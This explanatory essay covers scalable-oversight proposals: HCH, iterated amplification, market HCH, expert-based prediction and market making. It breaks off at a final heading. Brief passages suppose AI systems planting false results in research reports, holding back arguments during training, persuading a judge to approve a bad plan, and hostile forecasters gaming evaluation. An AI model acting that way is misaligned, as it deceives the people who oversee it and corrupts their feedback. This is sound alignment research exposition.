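# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH) and its market and debate rivals as models of idealised human judgement

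## What it means to ask what a well-informed person would conclude

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. A model writes several answers to a question, people mark the ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. This method assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They usually can for a recipe or a short summary, but often can't for a forty-page proof or a large body of code. In those cases, training rewards answers that look good to them, including answers with errors they missed.

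Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when the human judges have limited skill and time. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It runs for perhaps twelve hours in a sealed-off data centre, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. A system with the wrong goals could put false results in that paper, and a reader with only an afternoon to check it might never find them. Asking the system to justify its results doesn't solve the problem, because the reader may be no better at judging the justification than the results.

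Paul Christiano, who did much of the work on this problem, described where it might lead in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing much happens, and cannot learn what is going on or whom to hold accountable. He wants AI systems to have "intent alignment", meaning that they try to do what people want them to do. A person's approval is evidence of intent alignment only to the extent that the person understands what they are approving.

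One proposed remedy keeps the human as the judge but trains the model towards what that person would say under better conditions, rather than what they say after a quick look. Nobody has a record of that answer, so developers have to define it first and then approximate it with the people and models available. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post that first appeared in January 2016, Christiano calls the target "a human's enlightened judgment". His candidate for a precise definition is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can do the same in turn. He thought it was the best definition available but said it had plenty of problems.

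The idea goes back at least to Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which borrowed a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The approach is to specify a process of reflection and make its verdict the goal, instead of specifying directly what is good. Arbital's page *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good I would judge that world to be after idealised reflection. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the 2012 proposal as taking a mathematical model of one human brain, letting it think about the good for centuries, and adopting whatever scoring of worlds it arrives at. Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

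His post *Implementing our considered judgment* defines considered judgement using a few days of thought instead of centuries. A person spends those days on a question and can ask an oracle for their own considered judgement on any other question. Their considered judgement on the original question is whatever they write down at the end. The definition is circular, but it is more practical than the brain that thinks for centuries, because a real person can do the few days' work given some stand-in for the oracle.

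### Three kinds of better conditions

"Better conditions" for making a judgement can mean more time and help with reasoning, more information, or exposure to opposing arguments. Suppose a woman who is about to buy a house has to say whether it is worth the price. She may not have worked out the mortgage costs, in which case a free week and a friend who is good with figures would help. There may be damp behind the plaster, which she would need a surveyor to find. Even with the calculations and the survey, she may not have heard the best case against buying at all, which her brother, who is happy renting, could make.

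More time and help with thinking can greatly improve a person's conclusions, even without new facts. In Christiano's chess example, someone who wants to know whether White can win from a given position can ask the oracle about the position after each possible move. Each of those questions leads to further ones, until they reach positions where the game is over and the answer is plain. If the answers about those final positions are right, and the questions never loop back on themselves, then the answers to all the questions that led to them are right too. The person gets the right answer to a question far too large for them to think through alone.

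If the same person is asked exactly how much Mars weighs, they will do badly unless they already know enough to work it out or can find out within the few days. Christiano doubts that this is a real drawback. A machine that asks "What should I do?" can receive the answer "run an experiment". Defining considered judgement to include the results of every possible experiment wouldn't help, because the machine would still have to run the experiment before it could act on the result. His argument seems right for a machine deciding what to do next, but it is less reassuring when the model already has the facts and the person judging it doesn't.

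Hearing every argument differs from having more facts or more time to think. A person could think for a month without finding an argument that contains no new fact and takes a minute to follow. Hearing every argument also does not guarantee a sound conclusion, since some arguments persuade without being correct. Christiano worries that a person using his own method to search through every possible answer may end up with the most persuasive one instead of the true one.

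HCH mainly idealises the time and help a person has. Market making mainly idealises the person's exposure to arguments, with the aim that they hear every one. One model forecasts the person's final view while another looks for arguments that would move the forecast. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner, which gives each side a reason to bring up facts and objections that the judge would otherwise lack. These are differences of emphasis, since a good argument in a debate may well save the judge a week of thinking.

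### Predicting a person and improving on them

Much of this work relies on a model that can predict or imitate a person. A man who orders for his wife while she parks the car does both, since he predicts what she would choose and gives that answer in her place. A good enough predictor can always serve as an imitator, because its prediction can be used as the person's answer. But a perfect imitation of a person's quick judgement has all the faults of that judgement, so any improvement has to come from predicting what the person would say with help.

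Amplification strengthens a person's judgement by letting them call an assistant many times while they answer one question. Christiano's post on considered judgement expresses this idea in symbols, though it doesn't use the name. Let J be the assistant, a function that takes in a question and returns an answer. Let R[J] be the function that answers each question by giving it to the person for a few days, with J available throughout. Christiano regards R[J] as an improved version of J, since the person can ask J any number of questions and so should do at least as well as J alone. This assumes that the person uses the assistant sensibly.

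Each answer from R[J] takes several days. Distillation avoids this delay by training one fast model to reproduce the answers of the slow, amplified process. In Christiano's post, the machine answers 99% of questions by predicting what the person would have said, and the other 1% with the person's help. The answers produced with help go into a log, which the predictor uses to forecast later answers. The person consults the predictor while helping, so any improvement in the predictor also improves the help the person gets.

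### Where a process comes to rest

If one keeps improving J in this way, there may come a point where the improvement changes nothing. Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point: something that an operation leaves as it was. A page is a fixed point of proofreading when the proofreader hands it back without a mark. Christiano's definition of considered judgement is the equation

J = R[J],

which says that the person, with J at hand, gives exactly the answers J already gives. He notes that at least one such J always exists, provided that its answers may be partly random, by a standard result called Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Existence is a weak guarantee, though. A proofreader who can't spell will also hand back pages without a mark.

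An equilibrium is a related idea for situations with several participants. It is a state in which no participant would gain by being the only one to act differently. If everyone in a country drives on the right, for example, no driver would do better by switching to the left. Buhl and colleagues want rules for debate under which both debaters are honest in equilibrium, so that neither could earn a higher reward with a dishonest answer. Again, calling a state an equilibrium doesn't mean it is good. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which of the two a country will end up with.

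Markets also have equilibria, and an equilibrium price can be read as a probability. Suppose a share pays one dollar if it rains on Saturday and nothing otherwise. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%, because anyone confident that the chance was 90% could expect to profit by buying, and their buying would push the price up. This reading is approximate, since traders also care about risk and about tying up their money. Traders can't change whether it rains, but people can influence some other events. In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger considers what a stable price means in those cases. Roughly, it is the probability of the event after everyone has done what they can to influence it, even if nobody has done anything yet. If the event is a person coming to believe some claim, people can influence it by making arguments, and the stable price is a forecast of what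 the person will think after hearing them all.

Hubinger calls the result "a sort of reflective equilibrium", and Christiano uses the same term for J = R[J]. A reflective equilibrium is a view that further reflection would not change. The term comes from moral philosophy, where John Rawls used it for a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry *Reflective Equilibrium*. One starts with judgements about cases, looks for principles that fit and explain them, and revises whichever seems weaker until the two agree. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong may think of a surprise party, loosen the rule to allow it, meet a harder case, and keep revising until the rule fits their judgements about cases. In the demanding version that Rawls favoured, the person considers every principle that their judgements might plausibly fit, along with all the relevant philosophical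 arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach that state.

The philosophers' idea differs from the one in AI research. Rawls uses "considered judgements" for what a person brings to the process, the judgements they make when they are reasonably well informed, calm and without a stake in the result, whereas Christiano uses "considered judgement" for the outcome. Rawls's equilibrium also requires principles and judgements to fit together, while J = R[J] requires only that the person's answers stay the same when they consult those answers. The philosophers also don't promise that the result will last, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for a reflective equilibrium that shifts again when new considerations turn up. So a claim that a judgement "would not change" has to specify the kind of reflection, and HCH and market making specify different kinds.

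### Whether the target is good, and whether training would hit it

A driving test can measure the wrong skills, or a learner can pass a good test by memorising the route. Proposals for training AI systems can fail in both ways, and evidence that a proposal avoids one failure is only weak evidence that it avoids the other.

Suppose first that training worked perfectly, so that the model gave exactly the answers the scheme would produce with optimal models and as much time as it needed. Researchers call this the limit of the scheme. The question is then whether people would be right to want those answers. Christiano tests his own definition on a four-year-old. The child's considered judgement on political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child were available to consult. He thinks there is a good chance that adults are different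 in kind, because they know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?" and in a few days have time to use the replies. He finds the difference clear in chess, where an adult with this help would probably play perfectly and the child would still play terribly. He is hopeful about messier subjects but does not claim to have shown that the difference holds there. If there is no such difference, he concedes, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults would get the wrong answer too, though he still expects their considered judgement to be much wiser than they are now.

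Even if the limit is good, training might produce a model that aims at something else, or at nothing in particular. In a simple example from Christiano, a predictor that learns only from randomly generated questions could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still be useless, because nearly all of them are meaningless strings of characters. It could get every real question wrong with almost no effect on its score. His solution is to have the predictor generate practice questions like those people actually ask it.

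That solution makes the practice resemble the real work, but it leaves open what the model will do when the real work changes. Buhl and colleagues divide the alignment problem in a similar way. "Reward misspecification" means that the training objective doesn't match what the developers intend. "Goal misgeneralisation" means that the model fails to keep to the intended objective in situations unlike those it trained on. They also worry that a model might hold back during training. A debater might avoid certain strong counterarguments because training would reward them and make them more common, and the debate would then never reach the honest equilibrium its designers intended. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method yet. They propose to keep training the model while it is in use, and to use it only where a few mistakes can't do much damage. Even with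 those precautions, they do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind that a particular system is safe.

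## HCH, a person who can consult copies of themselves

Christiano defines HCH using a man named Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine to help him. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The last H in "HCH" stands for "HCH" itself, and Christiano credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, with the idea of using a recursive acronym.

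In symbols, let M(q) be the machine's answer to a question q, and let H(q, M) be Hugh's answer to q when he has M to consult. HCH is a machine for which

M(q) = H(q, M)

holds for every question q. This has the same form as J = R[J], Christiano's equation for considered judgement, but HCH doesn't fix how long the person has. As Rafael Harth points out in a comment on Christiano's post, this makes HCH a family of definitions, one for each choice of person and thinking time. Hugh with an hour per question and Hugh with a week per question may reach different conclusions, and Hugh's sister may disagree with both. Harth adds that each Hugh's clock has to stop while he waits for an answer.

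### Building HCH up from one Hugh

It sounds circular to define a machine by what a man would say if he had the machine. The circle disappears if the copies can only go down to a fixed depth. Call Hugh with no machine HCH-0. Then HCH-1 is Hugh with access to HCH-0, so he can put questions to copies of himself who have to work alone. HCH-2 is Hugh with access to HCH-1, and in general

HCH-0(q) = H(q, nothing)

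HCH-n(q) = H(q, HCH-(n−1)).

Each depth uses only the one before it. HCH without a number is what the sequence settles on as n grows, if it settles.

The sequence of HCH machines settles on an answer to any question for which the chain of consultations ends. Suppose every Hugh at the bottom of HCH-4 can answer his question without wanting help. Giving him a machine to consult doesn't change his answer, so HCH-5 and every greater depth give the same answer as HCH-4. If the questions lead back to one another, the equation that defines HCH may have several solutions, some of them bad.

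Whether the recursion ends depends on how Hugh behaves. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on the post, asked how it could ever end. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and nobody does any work. A commenter called Vaniver agreed that passing the question on unchanged would fail, but described a strategy that works, in which Hugh answers any question he can handle and splits any other into smaller ones. He can attach to each question a record of the ones that led to it, so that a copy can notice a loop. A copy who gets stuck can also report that he made no progress.

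Kennaway still doubted that this gained anything, because Hugh would have reached the same answer unaided, only more slowly. That might be true if Hugh had unlimited time. But if each Hugh has only an hour, the copies together can do far more work than one Hugh could alone. The fair comparison is with a single Hugh who thinks for a very long time, and how closely many short efforts can match one long one is an open question.

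### Should the town build a bridge?

Suppose a town council asks Hugh whether to replace its ferry with a bridge. Each Hugh has an hour to answer, and every Hugh with a machine uses it to ask three questions. The table shows one chain of questions, from the council's question down to depth four.

| Who answers | Number of Hughs | One of the questions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| HCH-4 | 1 | Should the town build the bridge? |
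| HCH-3 | 3 | What would the bridge cost over its lifetime? |
| HCH-2 | 9 | What would the foundations cost? |
| HCH-1 | 27 | How far down is firm ground on the east bank? |
| HCH-0 | 81 | Where does the clay end, according to these borehole readings? |

In all, 121 Hughs take part (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Together they do about three working weeks of thinking.

The Hugh at the top sees the council's question, the three questions he wrote and the three answers. He sees nothing from the other 117 Hughs. If the answer about cost is "£40 million, mostly for foundations", he can accept it or use one of his remaining questions to have a copy check it. The Hugh with the borehole readings sees a few numbers and a question about clay. He doesn't know that anyone is planning a bridge unless the message mentions it.

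Hughs at the same level can't see each other's work either. The one who estimates the cost might assume two lanes while the one who estimates the traffic assumes four, and the Hugh at the top would then compare the cost of a two-lane bridge with the benefits of a four-lane one. He can prevent this by stating the number of lanes in both questions, if he thinks of it. The two might also each ask how many people will live in the town in twenty years, duplicating the work. Vaniver noticed the same waste in mathematical proofs, where Hughs in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

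All the copies start the hour with the same memories, skills and values. The values matter because facts alone can't settle the council's question. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through a similar choice between two designs for a public transit system. It splits the choice into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, then into narrower ones about matters such as waiting times and interest rates on debt. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs much later. In the bridge case, HCH always relies on Hugh to judge whether a shorter drive is worth a noisier riverbank. If Hugh were a ferryman who stood to lose work to the bridge, HCH might advise against it on the same facts.

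### Weak and strong HCH

The borehole readings have to reach the Hughs at the bottom of the tree. In weak HCH, copies exchange only messages short enough for a person to read, so the lower Hughs know only what the Hughs above them have read and passed on about the council's plans. If the council's file is 900 pages long, the Hugh at the top can read only a small part of it in his hour, and none of the copies see the rest.

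Strong HCH avoids this bottleneck by allowing pointers. A pointer is a short reference that lets Hugh pass on a text or object without reading the whole thing. He might write "Using file F, estimate the cost of the bridge", where F refers to all 900 pages. The copy who receives this can pass F on with a narrower question about one part of it. If the 81 Hughs at the bottom divided the file evenly, each would read about eleven pages. A copy can also send up a reference to a 200-page design, and the Hugh who receives it can ask other copies to check the design without opening it himself.

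Adam Shimi notes in *Epistemology of HCH* that Christiano's original definition describes what researchers now call weak HCH. The distinction affects how much one can expect of the scheme. The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano to name the hardest problem that HCH could solve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thinking each, which comes to about 1.1 billion Hughs and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if pointers were allowed. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Pointers don't fully answer this objection, because a copy can use them to refer to a textbook but still has only a day to understand it.

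### What the limit is meant to represent

People often fail to separate the questions of whether HCH is safe, whether it is practical and what it can compute. Shimi thinks much of the confusion clears up once people say whether they take HCH to be a definition of enlightened judgement, a scheme for a safe question-answerer, or a model of computation.

A definition of enlightened judgement is hard to test because nobody has examples of enlightened judgement to compare it with. Shimi proposes testing HCH against people's intuitions instead. For instance, it seems that an enlightened judgement should draw on many perspectives, not just the most obvious one, and shouldn't change without new information. HCH fits both intuitions fairly well. Hugh can ask his copies to consider the bridge from the point of view of the ferry's crew or the people who live by the river, and by definition his answer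 stays the same when he consults HCH about it.

It also seems that an enlightened judgement about a question should answer that question. Shimi, borrowing an argument that Joe Collman made about debate, argues that a very altruistic Hugh might instead write whatever he thinks would most help the world, such as a cure for a type of cancer, and give no advice about the bridge. The equation M(q) = H(q, M) allows this. Whether it happens depends on what Hugh is like and how he understands his job.

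Someone who treats HCH as a scheme assumes it is safe and asks how closely developers could approximate it and what resources that would take. Shimi contrasts HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what a person truly wants as what they would want if they knew all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. That proposal sets a target but doesn't explain how to build anything, whereas HCH at least describes a structure to imitate, made up of a person, questions and answers. Experiments in which real people split up questions test how much an approximation could do, but not whether a perfect HCH would be safe.

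As a model of computation, HCH resembles a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer. One can replace Hugh with a component whose abilities are known, then work out which problems a network of such components could solve. But nobody can describe Hugh formally, and Shimi doubts that assumptions such as "cooperative" or "reasonable" are any easier to formalise than good judgement itself. A theorem about the component therefore applies to HCH only to the extent that Hugh resembles it.

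### Training a model towards HCH

Nobody can run an endless tree of people, or even make 121 copies of one man. Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at the same answers by repeating amplification and distillation. In the bridge example, developers would start by giving Hugh an untrained model. Its answers would be useless, so Hugh would answer as he would alone, which is HCH-0. The developers would train the model to reproduce those answers. They would then give Hugh the trained model, which would make his answers those of HCH-1, and train the model on those. If every round of training worked perfectly, the model would answer like HCH-4 after five rounds. Each round would need only one Hugh and one layer of questions.

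Accounts differ on the starting point. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) starts with a model, A[0], already trained to near human level. A person and several copies of A[0] then work together as a stronger system, A[1].

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) leads towards a model that matches Amp(M), which is the fixed point that defines HCH. Hubinger states that reaching it would take unlimited training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Any real training run will therefore stop short of HCH, and the argument about the limit doesn't establish how far short.

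Christiano and his co-authors tested a version of the method in 2018. In their set-up, four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers sample questions with help from the current model, X, and the system records each question he asks and the answer he finally gives.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict what the person would ask and conclude.
3. This second model takes the person's place and, with help from X, answers a much larger number of questions.
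4. X trains on those questions and answers.

X gives random answers at first, so the person can answer only the questions he could have handled alone. X learns those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into pieces that X can handle, and X learns those answers too.

The experiments used five puzzles with known solutions, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues found that X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, although the method needed about twice as much computation per question. The method also needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples.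 X became slightly less accurate with each increase in difficulty, because a harder answer depends on several easier ones all being right.

These results are good evidence that the training loop can work without an answer key. But no person took part, so, as the paper says, they don't show that a person could split a real question into smaller ones. The paper also says that the training questions have to include the kinds of smaller questions that splitting produces. A model meant to advise on bridges therefore also needs practice with borehole readings.

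The tree of Hughs only helps to produce training data, and the developers discard it afterwards. The finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route, perhaps with rules of thumb that apply to the whole problem at once. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because splitting a problem up is often an inefficient way to solve it. Since the route may differ, the tree can't serve as an explanation of how the model reached an answer.

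### HCH with a predictor or a reinforcement learner

Christiano also defined versions of HCH based on algorithms that developers might actually have. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. A market can replace P.

HCHᴾ and P's prediction of HCH are easy to confuse, but they can give opposite answers. Suppose the machine's answer to Hugh puts firm ground 8 metres down when it is actually 25 metres down. A real Hugh would believe this and recommend the bridge, and HCHᴾ forecasts what he will say, so its correct output is "build". P's prediction of HCH forecasts what an ideal Hugh with perfect copies would say. If those copies would have found the true depth and judged the bridge too expensive, the correct output is "don't build". P might have learned enough geology from its data to predict this correctly.

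Christiano says that HCHᴾ will generally make worse predictions than HCH but is easier to implement. Developers can check a forecast of HCHᴾ by giving Hugh access to P, asking him about the bridge and comparing his answer with the forecast. They can't check a forecast of HCH this way, because nobody has ever seen HCH answer a question. But because Hugh consults P in HCHᴾ, mistakes in P's earlier answers affect what he says next, and P is then correct to predict the mistaken result.

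The other version uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce outputs that earn a high score. Given such a learner A, Christiano defines max-HCHᴬ as A's output when it maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. For the bridge, A would propose a plan, Hugh would question the machine about the plan's costs and risks, and A's reward would be the rating he then gave. Hugh has to recognise a good plan but needn't be able to write one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use rewards of this kind instead of imitation. But A would also earn a high rating for a bad plan if it could persuade Hugh that the plan was good.

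Harth describes how one might build the predictor version one depth at a time, with a round of training for each. Reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds, so developers can only approach even the versions that use real algorithms.

### Why trust in Hugh might extend to HCH

HCH is attractive partly because its definition is precise. Once someone has chosen the person, the time and the rules for messages, the equation sets the condition HCH must satisfy, and nobody has to define wisdom or goodness first. HCH is also attractive because each step is something people do all the time. Hugh reads a question, asks for help with parts of it and writes an answer, much as the head of a small office does. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies are in some ways easier to manage than staff, since there are no office politics or conflicting interests.

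The strongest reason to trust HCH is that each depth builds on the one before. Suppose Hugh answers responsibly when he works alone, and also whenever the machine he consults does. Then HCH-1 is responsible because HCH-0 is, HCH-2 is responsible because HCH-1 is, and so on to any depth. A person could therefore trust an enormous system after examining one man and one kind of step. Hubinger makes a related argument about the limit. Because HCH consists entirely of humans, and developers can control what those humans do, he thinks developers should be able to ensure that all the pressure towards a result comes from people. He calls this a hope and accepts that the humans in the tree might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

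The argument is valid, but it depends on the second supposition holding every time. If each of the 121 Hughs independently had a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruined the final answer, the chance of no such mistake would be only about 30%. With a billion Hughs, there would be practically no chance. Hugh therefore has to use some of his questions to look for errors. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if the error-correcting step removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that a careful person could remove errors faster than they appear, and the case for trusting HCH is only as strong as that intuition.

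### Christiano's hopes and doubts

Christiano hoped that each version using a real predictor, learner or market would, in the best case, be as capable as the algorithm inside it and aligned with the person's enlightened judgement, as HCH would assess it. He added that this applied at least when the person was "suitably prudent and wise".

Christiano was unsure about both. By definition, none of these systems can be more capable than its underlying algorithm, but each may be less capable. His intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner and that HCHᴾ and the market version probably couldn't match theirs. He didn't explain why, but the bridge example suggests a possible reason. If P can predict from its data that the east bank will flood, and no Hugh would ever think of it, HCHᴾ will leave the flood out because it is designed to predict what Hugh would say. A learner optimised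 for Hugh's approval can mention the flood and show him why it matters. Christiano thought it was just as unclear whether the systems would continue to reflect the person's judgement.

The two hopes are also in tension. If Hugh refuses to act on arguments he can't follow, he is harder to mislead, so the system is more likely to serve his interests, but it is also less capable. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could achieve both goals.

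William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the risk that some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or a form of blackmail, could turn one copy against the system, and that this copy could then pass the input on to others. The more copies there are, the more likely one is to meet such an input. Christiano proposed letting each copy see only messages from a small, fixed set, and checking that nothing in the set could corrupt a copy. Copies could still pass on larger material without looking at it. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would probably not be. Saunders estimates that these sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English.

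A Hugh who can read only ten words at a time has lost much of what made him useful. Saunders observes that a list of Hugh's responses to every possible message could replace him. People also use knowledge they can't put into words when they see a whole problem at once, which this Hugh never does. Christiano accepted that Hugh would do worse than an ordinary person at some tasks, such as translating a sentence, but thought it would be enough if Hugh knew how to use human translators safely. Saunders became more nervous about the approach, because a model trained this way would no longer learn from people how to reason. People would first have to work out the reasoning in small explicit steps, including for philosophical questions that nobody yet knows how to settle.

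## Markets that predict what a person will conclude

Two proposals with similar names use the idea of a market to predict a person's judgement. In market HCH, Christiano's version of HCH with a market as its predictor, traders bet on what a person will say after consulting the same market. Hubinger's market making, which he proposed in 2020, uses two AI models instead of traders, and the market is an analogy for how training rewards them.

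### Market HCH

In market HCH, instead of consulting copies of himself, Hugh consults market prices, which reflect traders' guesses at what those copies would answer. Suppose a share pays $1 if Hugh recommends the bridge. While he considers the question, he can look up the prices of other shares, such as one that pays $1 if he would put the cost of the foundations above £20 million. That price is the traders' estimate of how likely he would be to give that answer if he spent his hour on the foundations and could see all the other prices.

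Hugh can't spend an hour on every question in the market, yet traders need to know how their bets will pay out. A lottery takes care of this. The organisers draw one question in a hundred at random, ask Hugh to answer it with the market's help, and pay out according to his answer. They cancel the bets on the other ninety-nine and refund the stakes. Suppose a trader can buy a share at price p and thinks the chance that Hugh will say yes is q. If s is the chance that the organisers draw the question, her expected profit is

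s × (q − p).

A small s reduces her profit but can't turn it into a loss. She still gains by buying when the price is below her estimate and selling when it is above. The price should therefore settle near the traders' honest forecast, even for questions that Hugh never answers.

When s, the chance of a draw, is small, traders have less incentive to do research. If a trader's research shows that a share is 20 cents too cheap, and s is 1%, she can expect to make a fifth of a cent per share, so she would need 2,500 shares to cover $5 of research. The organisers can make up for this with larger stakes or subsidies. They also have to keep the draw random, because if Hugh answered only the questions he found easy, the price on a question that looked hard would forecast his answer in the case where it turned out to be easy.

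Using markets to consult a judge less often has also attracted interest outside AI safety. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a 2024 proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who called it "distilled human judgement". Someone with a trusted but expensive way of deciding things, such as a jury or an expert appraisal, opens markets on what the decision would be and uses the expensive method only occasionally. In market HCH, the judge also reads the prices before deciding.

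Because Hugh reads the prices, traders can influence the answer they are betting on. Someone who owns many "build" shares might push down the price of the share on expensive foundations, so that Hugh thinks the foundations will be cheap. Other traders could profit by correcting the price, which gives some protection, but a person who stands to make $2,000 on the bridge would still come out ahead after losing $200 on the foundations. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), in a review of research on markets whose forecasts affect the outcome, mentions elections in which voters respond to the predictions, and a setting where good equilibria occur only if some of the decision-makers are unlikely to trade. In market HCH, the obvious precaution is to stop Hugh from trading, since he could buy cheap shares and then give the answer that makes them pay.

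Christiano doubted that market HCH could match its participants' abilities. In an alternative version of his post, he called its chances "much dicier" than those of the version based on reinforcement learning. Traders have no way to volunteer what they know. An engineer might know that the only suitable steel supplier is about to go bankrupt, but if no Hugh would ask about the supplier, she would lose money by betting as though one had.

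### Predicting one answer and predicting thousands

Market prices come from people who may be mistaken or dishonest. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who worked on Christiano's ideas, examined a similar problem in *Predicting HCH using expert advice*. She asked how well a system could predict HCH by relying on a set of forecasting programs, which she calls experts, when nobody knows which of them to trust.

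She was fairly hopeful about predicting one human's answer to a single question. If the credible experts nearly agree on what the human will say, the system gives their forecast. Otherwise, it asks the human and uses the answer to find out which experts were wrong. Computer scientists call this KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". If one of K experts is right, then with high probability the system's forecasts stay within a chosen error ε of that expert's, and the number of times it has to ask the human grows roughly as K/ε².

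HCH combines many answers, and the combined result is much harder to predict. In Taylor's example, the human will answer 0 to one of two questions and 1 to the other, but the system can't tell which is which, so the best it can do on each question is give 0 and 1 even odds. The true total is always 1, but if the system simulates the two answers separately and adds them, it gets 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time.

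An expert might know that the two answers always differ, but it couldn't show this if asked one question at a time, because a rival that treated the answers as unrelated would make the same forecast for each. The system could test the experts by asking both questions together, but this takes a lot of resources when thousands of answers depend on one another. Taylor wrote that she had "basically given up" on predicting large computations of this kind from untrusted experts.

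Market HCH has the same weakness if every share concerns a single question. The prices might show that Hugh is as likely to plan for two lanes as for four in both the cost estimate and the traffic estimate, but not whether he would choose the same number in each. Organisers could add shares that pay only for particular combinations of answers, but ten yes-or-no questions already have 1,024 combinations.

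Taylor proposed using the system's predictions to build something like HCH instead of predicting HCH exactly. Each consultation draws a new answer from the system's forecast of the human, as if the person were consulting a clone with a slightly different personality. If the system gives Bob even odds of preferring blue or green, two clones of Bob will disagree about his favourite colour half the time. Taylor thought people could work with such clones for most purposes, particularly if the system knew them well enough to keep the differences small. Christiano told her he was optimistic about this version and pessimistic about predicting HCH itself.

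She also described safeguards against errors that spread. The system could ask several clones the same question and take the majority answer. Christiano suggested another, in which the system gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any credible expert gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If nine experts give a harmful answer a 0.1% chance and the tenth gives it 30%, the system gives it 0.1% before rescaling.

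Taylor later doubted her hopeful result about accuracy on single questions. The result assumes an expert that makes the best possible use of its information, which no program with limited computing power can do. A hostile expert could put all its effort into a narrow set of questions and beat the honest experts there. If the system judged the experts on those questions, it would discard the honest ones.

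### The market-making loop

Market making gives someone a reason to bring up what Hugh would never have asked about. It uses two AI models, a predictor M and an adversary Adv, with Hugh as the judge H. For a yes-or-no question, a training run in *AI safety via market making* goes as follows:

1. M reads the question and forecasts the probability that Hugh will give to "yes" at the end of the run.
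2. Adv writes an argument intended to change M's forecast as much as possible.
3. The system adds the argument to the text, and M forecasts again.
4. Adv and M continue in turn until the forecast stops moving or they reach a set number of rounds.
5. Hugh reads the question and all the arguments, and gives his own probability.

Hugh makes one judgement per run, however many rounds there are. During the rounds, M's forecast is used in place of his opinion, and Adv's reward depends on how far that forecast moves.

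Training needs a loss for each model, which is a score that it tries to make as low as possible. Let pₜ be M's forecast in round t, and let p* be the probability that Hugh gives at the end. One can write the losses as

M's loss in round t = −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ)

Adv's loss in round t = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

M's loss is lowest when its forecast equals p*. Adv's loss is the negative of the distance between two successive forecasts, so a bigger change lowers its loss. The last round has no next forecast, so Hubinger suggests either setting Adv's loss there to zero or running M once more.

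The table shows an invented run on the question "Should the town build the bridge?", in which Hugh ends with a probability of 0.20. Adv's reward is its loss without the minus sign.

| Round | M's forecast | Adv's argument | Adv's reward | M's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | The ferry fails to run on forty days a year. | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.80 | Deep clay would double the cost of the foundations. | 0.50 | 1.33 |
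| 3 | 0.30 | A second ferry would cover most of the lost days. | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.20 | Nothing Adv can write changes the forecast. | 0 | 0.50 |

Adv argues for the bridge in round 1 and against it in round 2 because it argues in whichever direction moves the forecast further. M's loss stays at 0.50 even in round 4, when its forecast is exactly right, because Hugh isn't certain.

M incurs a loss in every round, including the first, when it has seen no arguments, so over many runs it should learn to account for arguments before they appear. A well-trained M that reads only the question about the bridge should answer 0.20 immediately, already accounting for the clay and the second ferry. After training, developers keep M as the product and discard Adv. Users get an answer without reading any arguments, and Hugh has to read them only during training.

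Hubinger didn't expect Adv to be of much use by itself. M keeps learning from what Adv finds, so an argument that once earned a reward may later stop earning one. He thought developers could probably train both models by adapting existing language models, but he didn't know how well this would work and called for experiments.

### Why an argument resembles a trade

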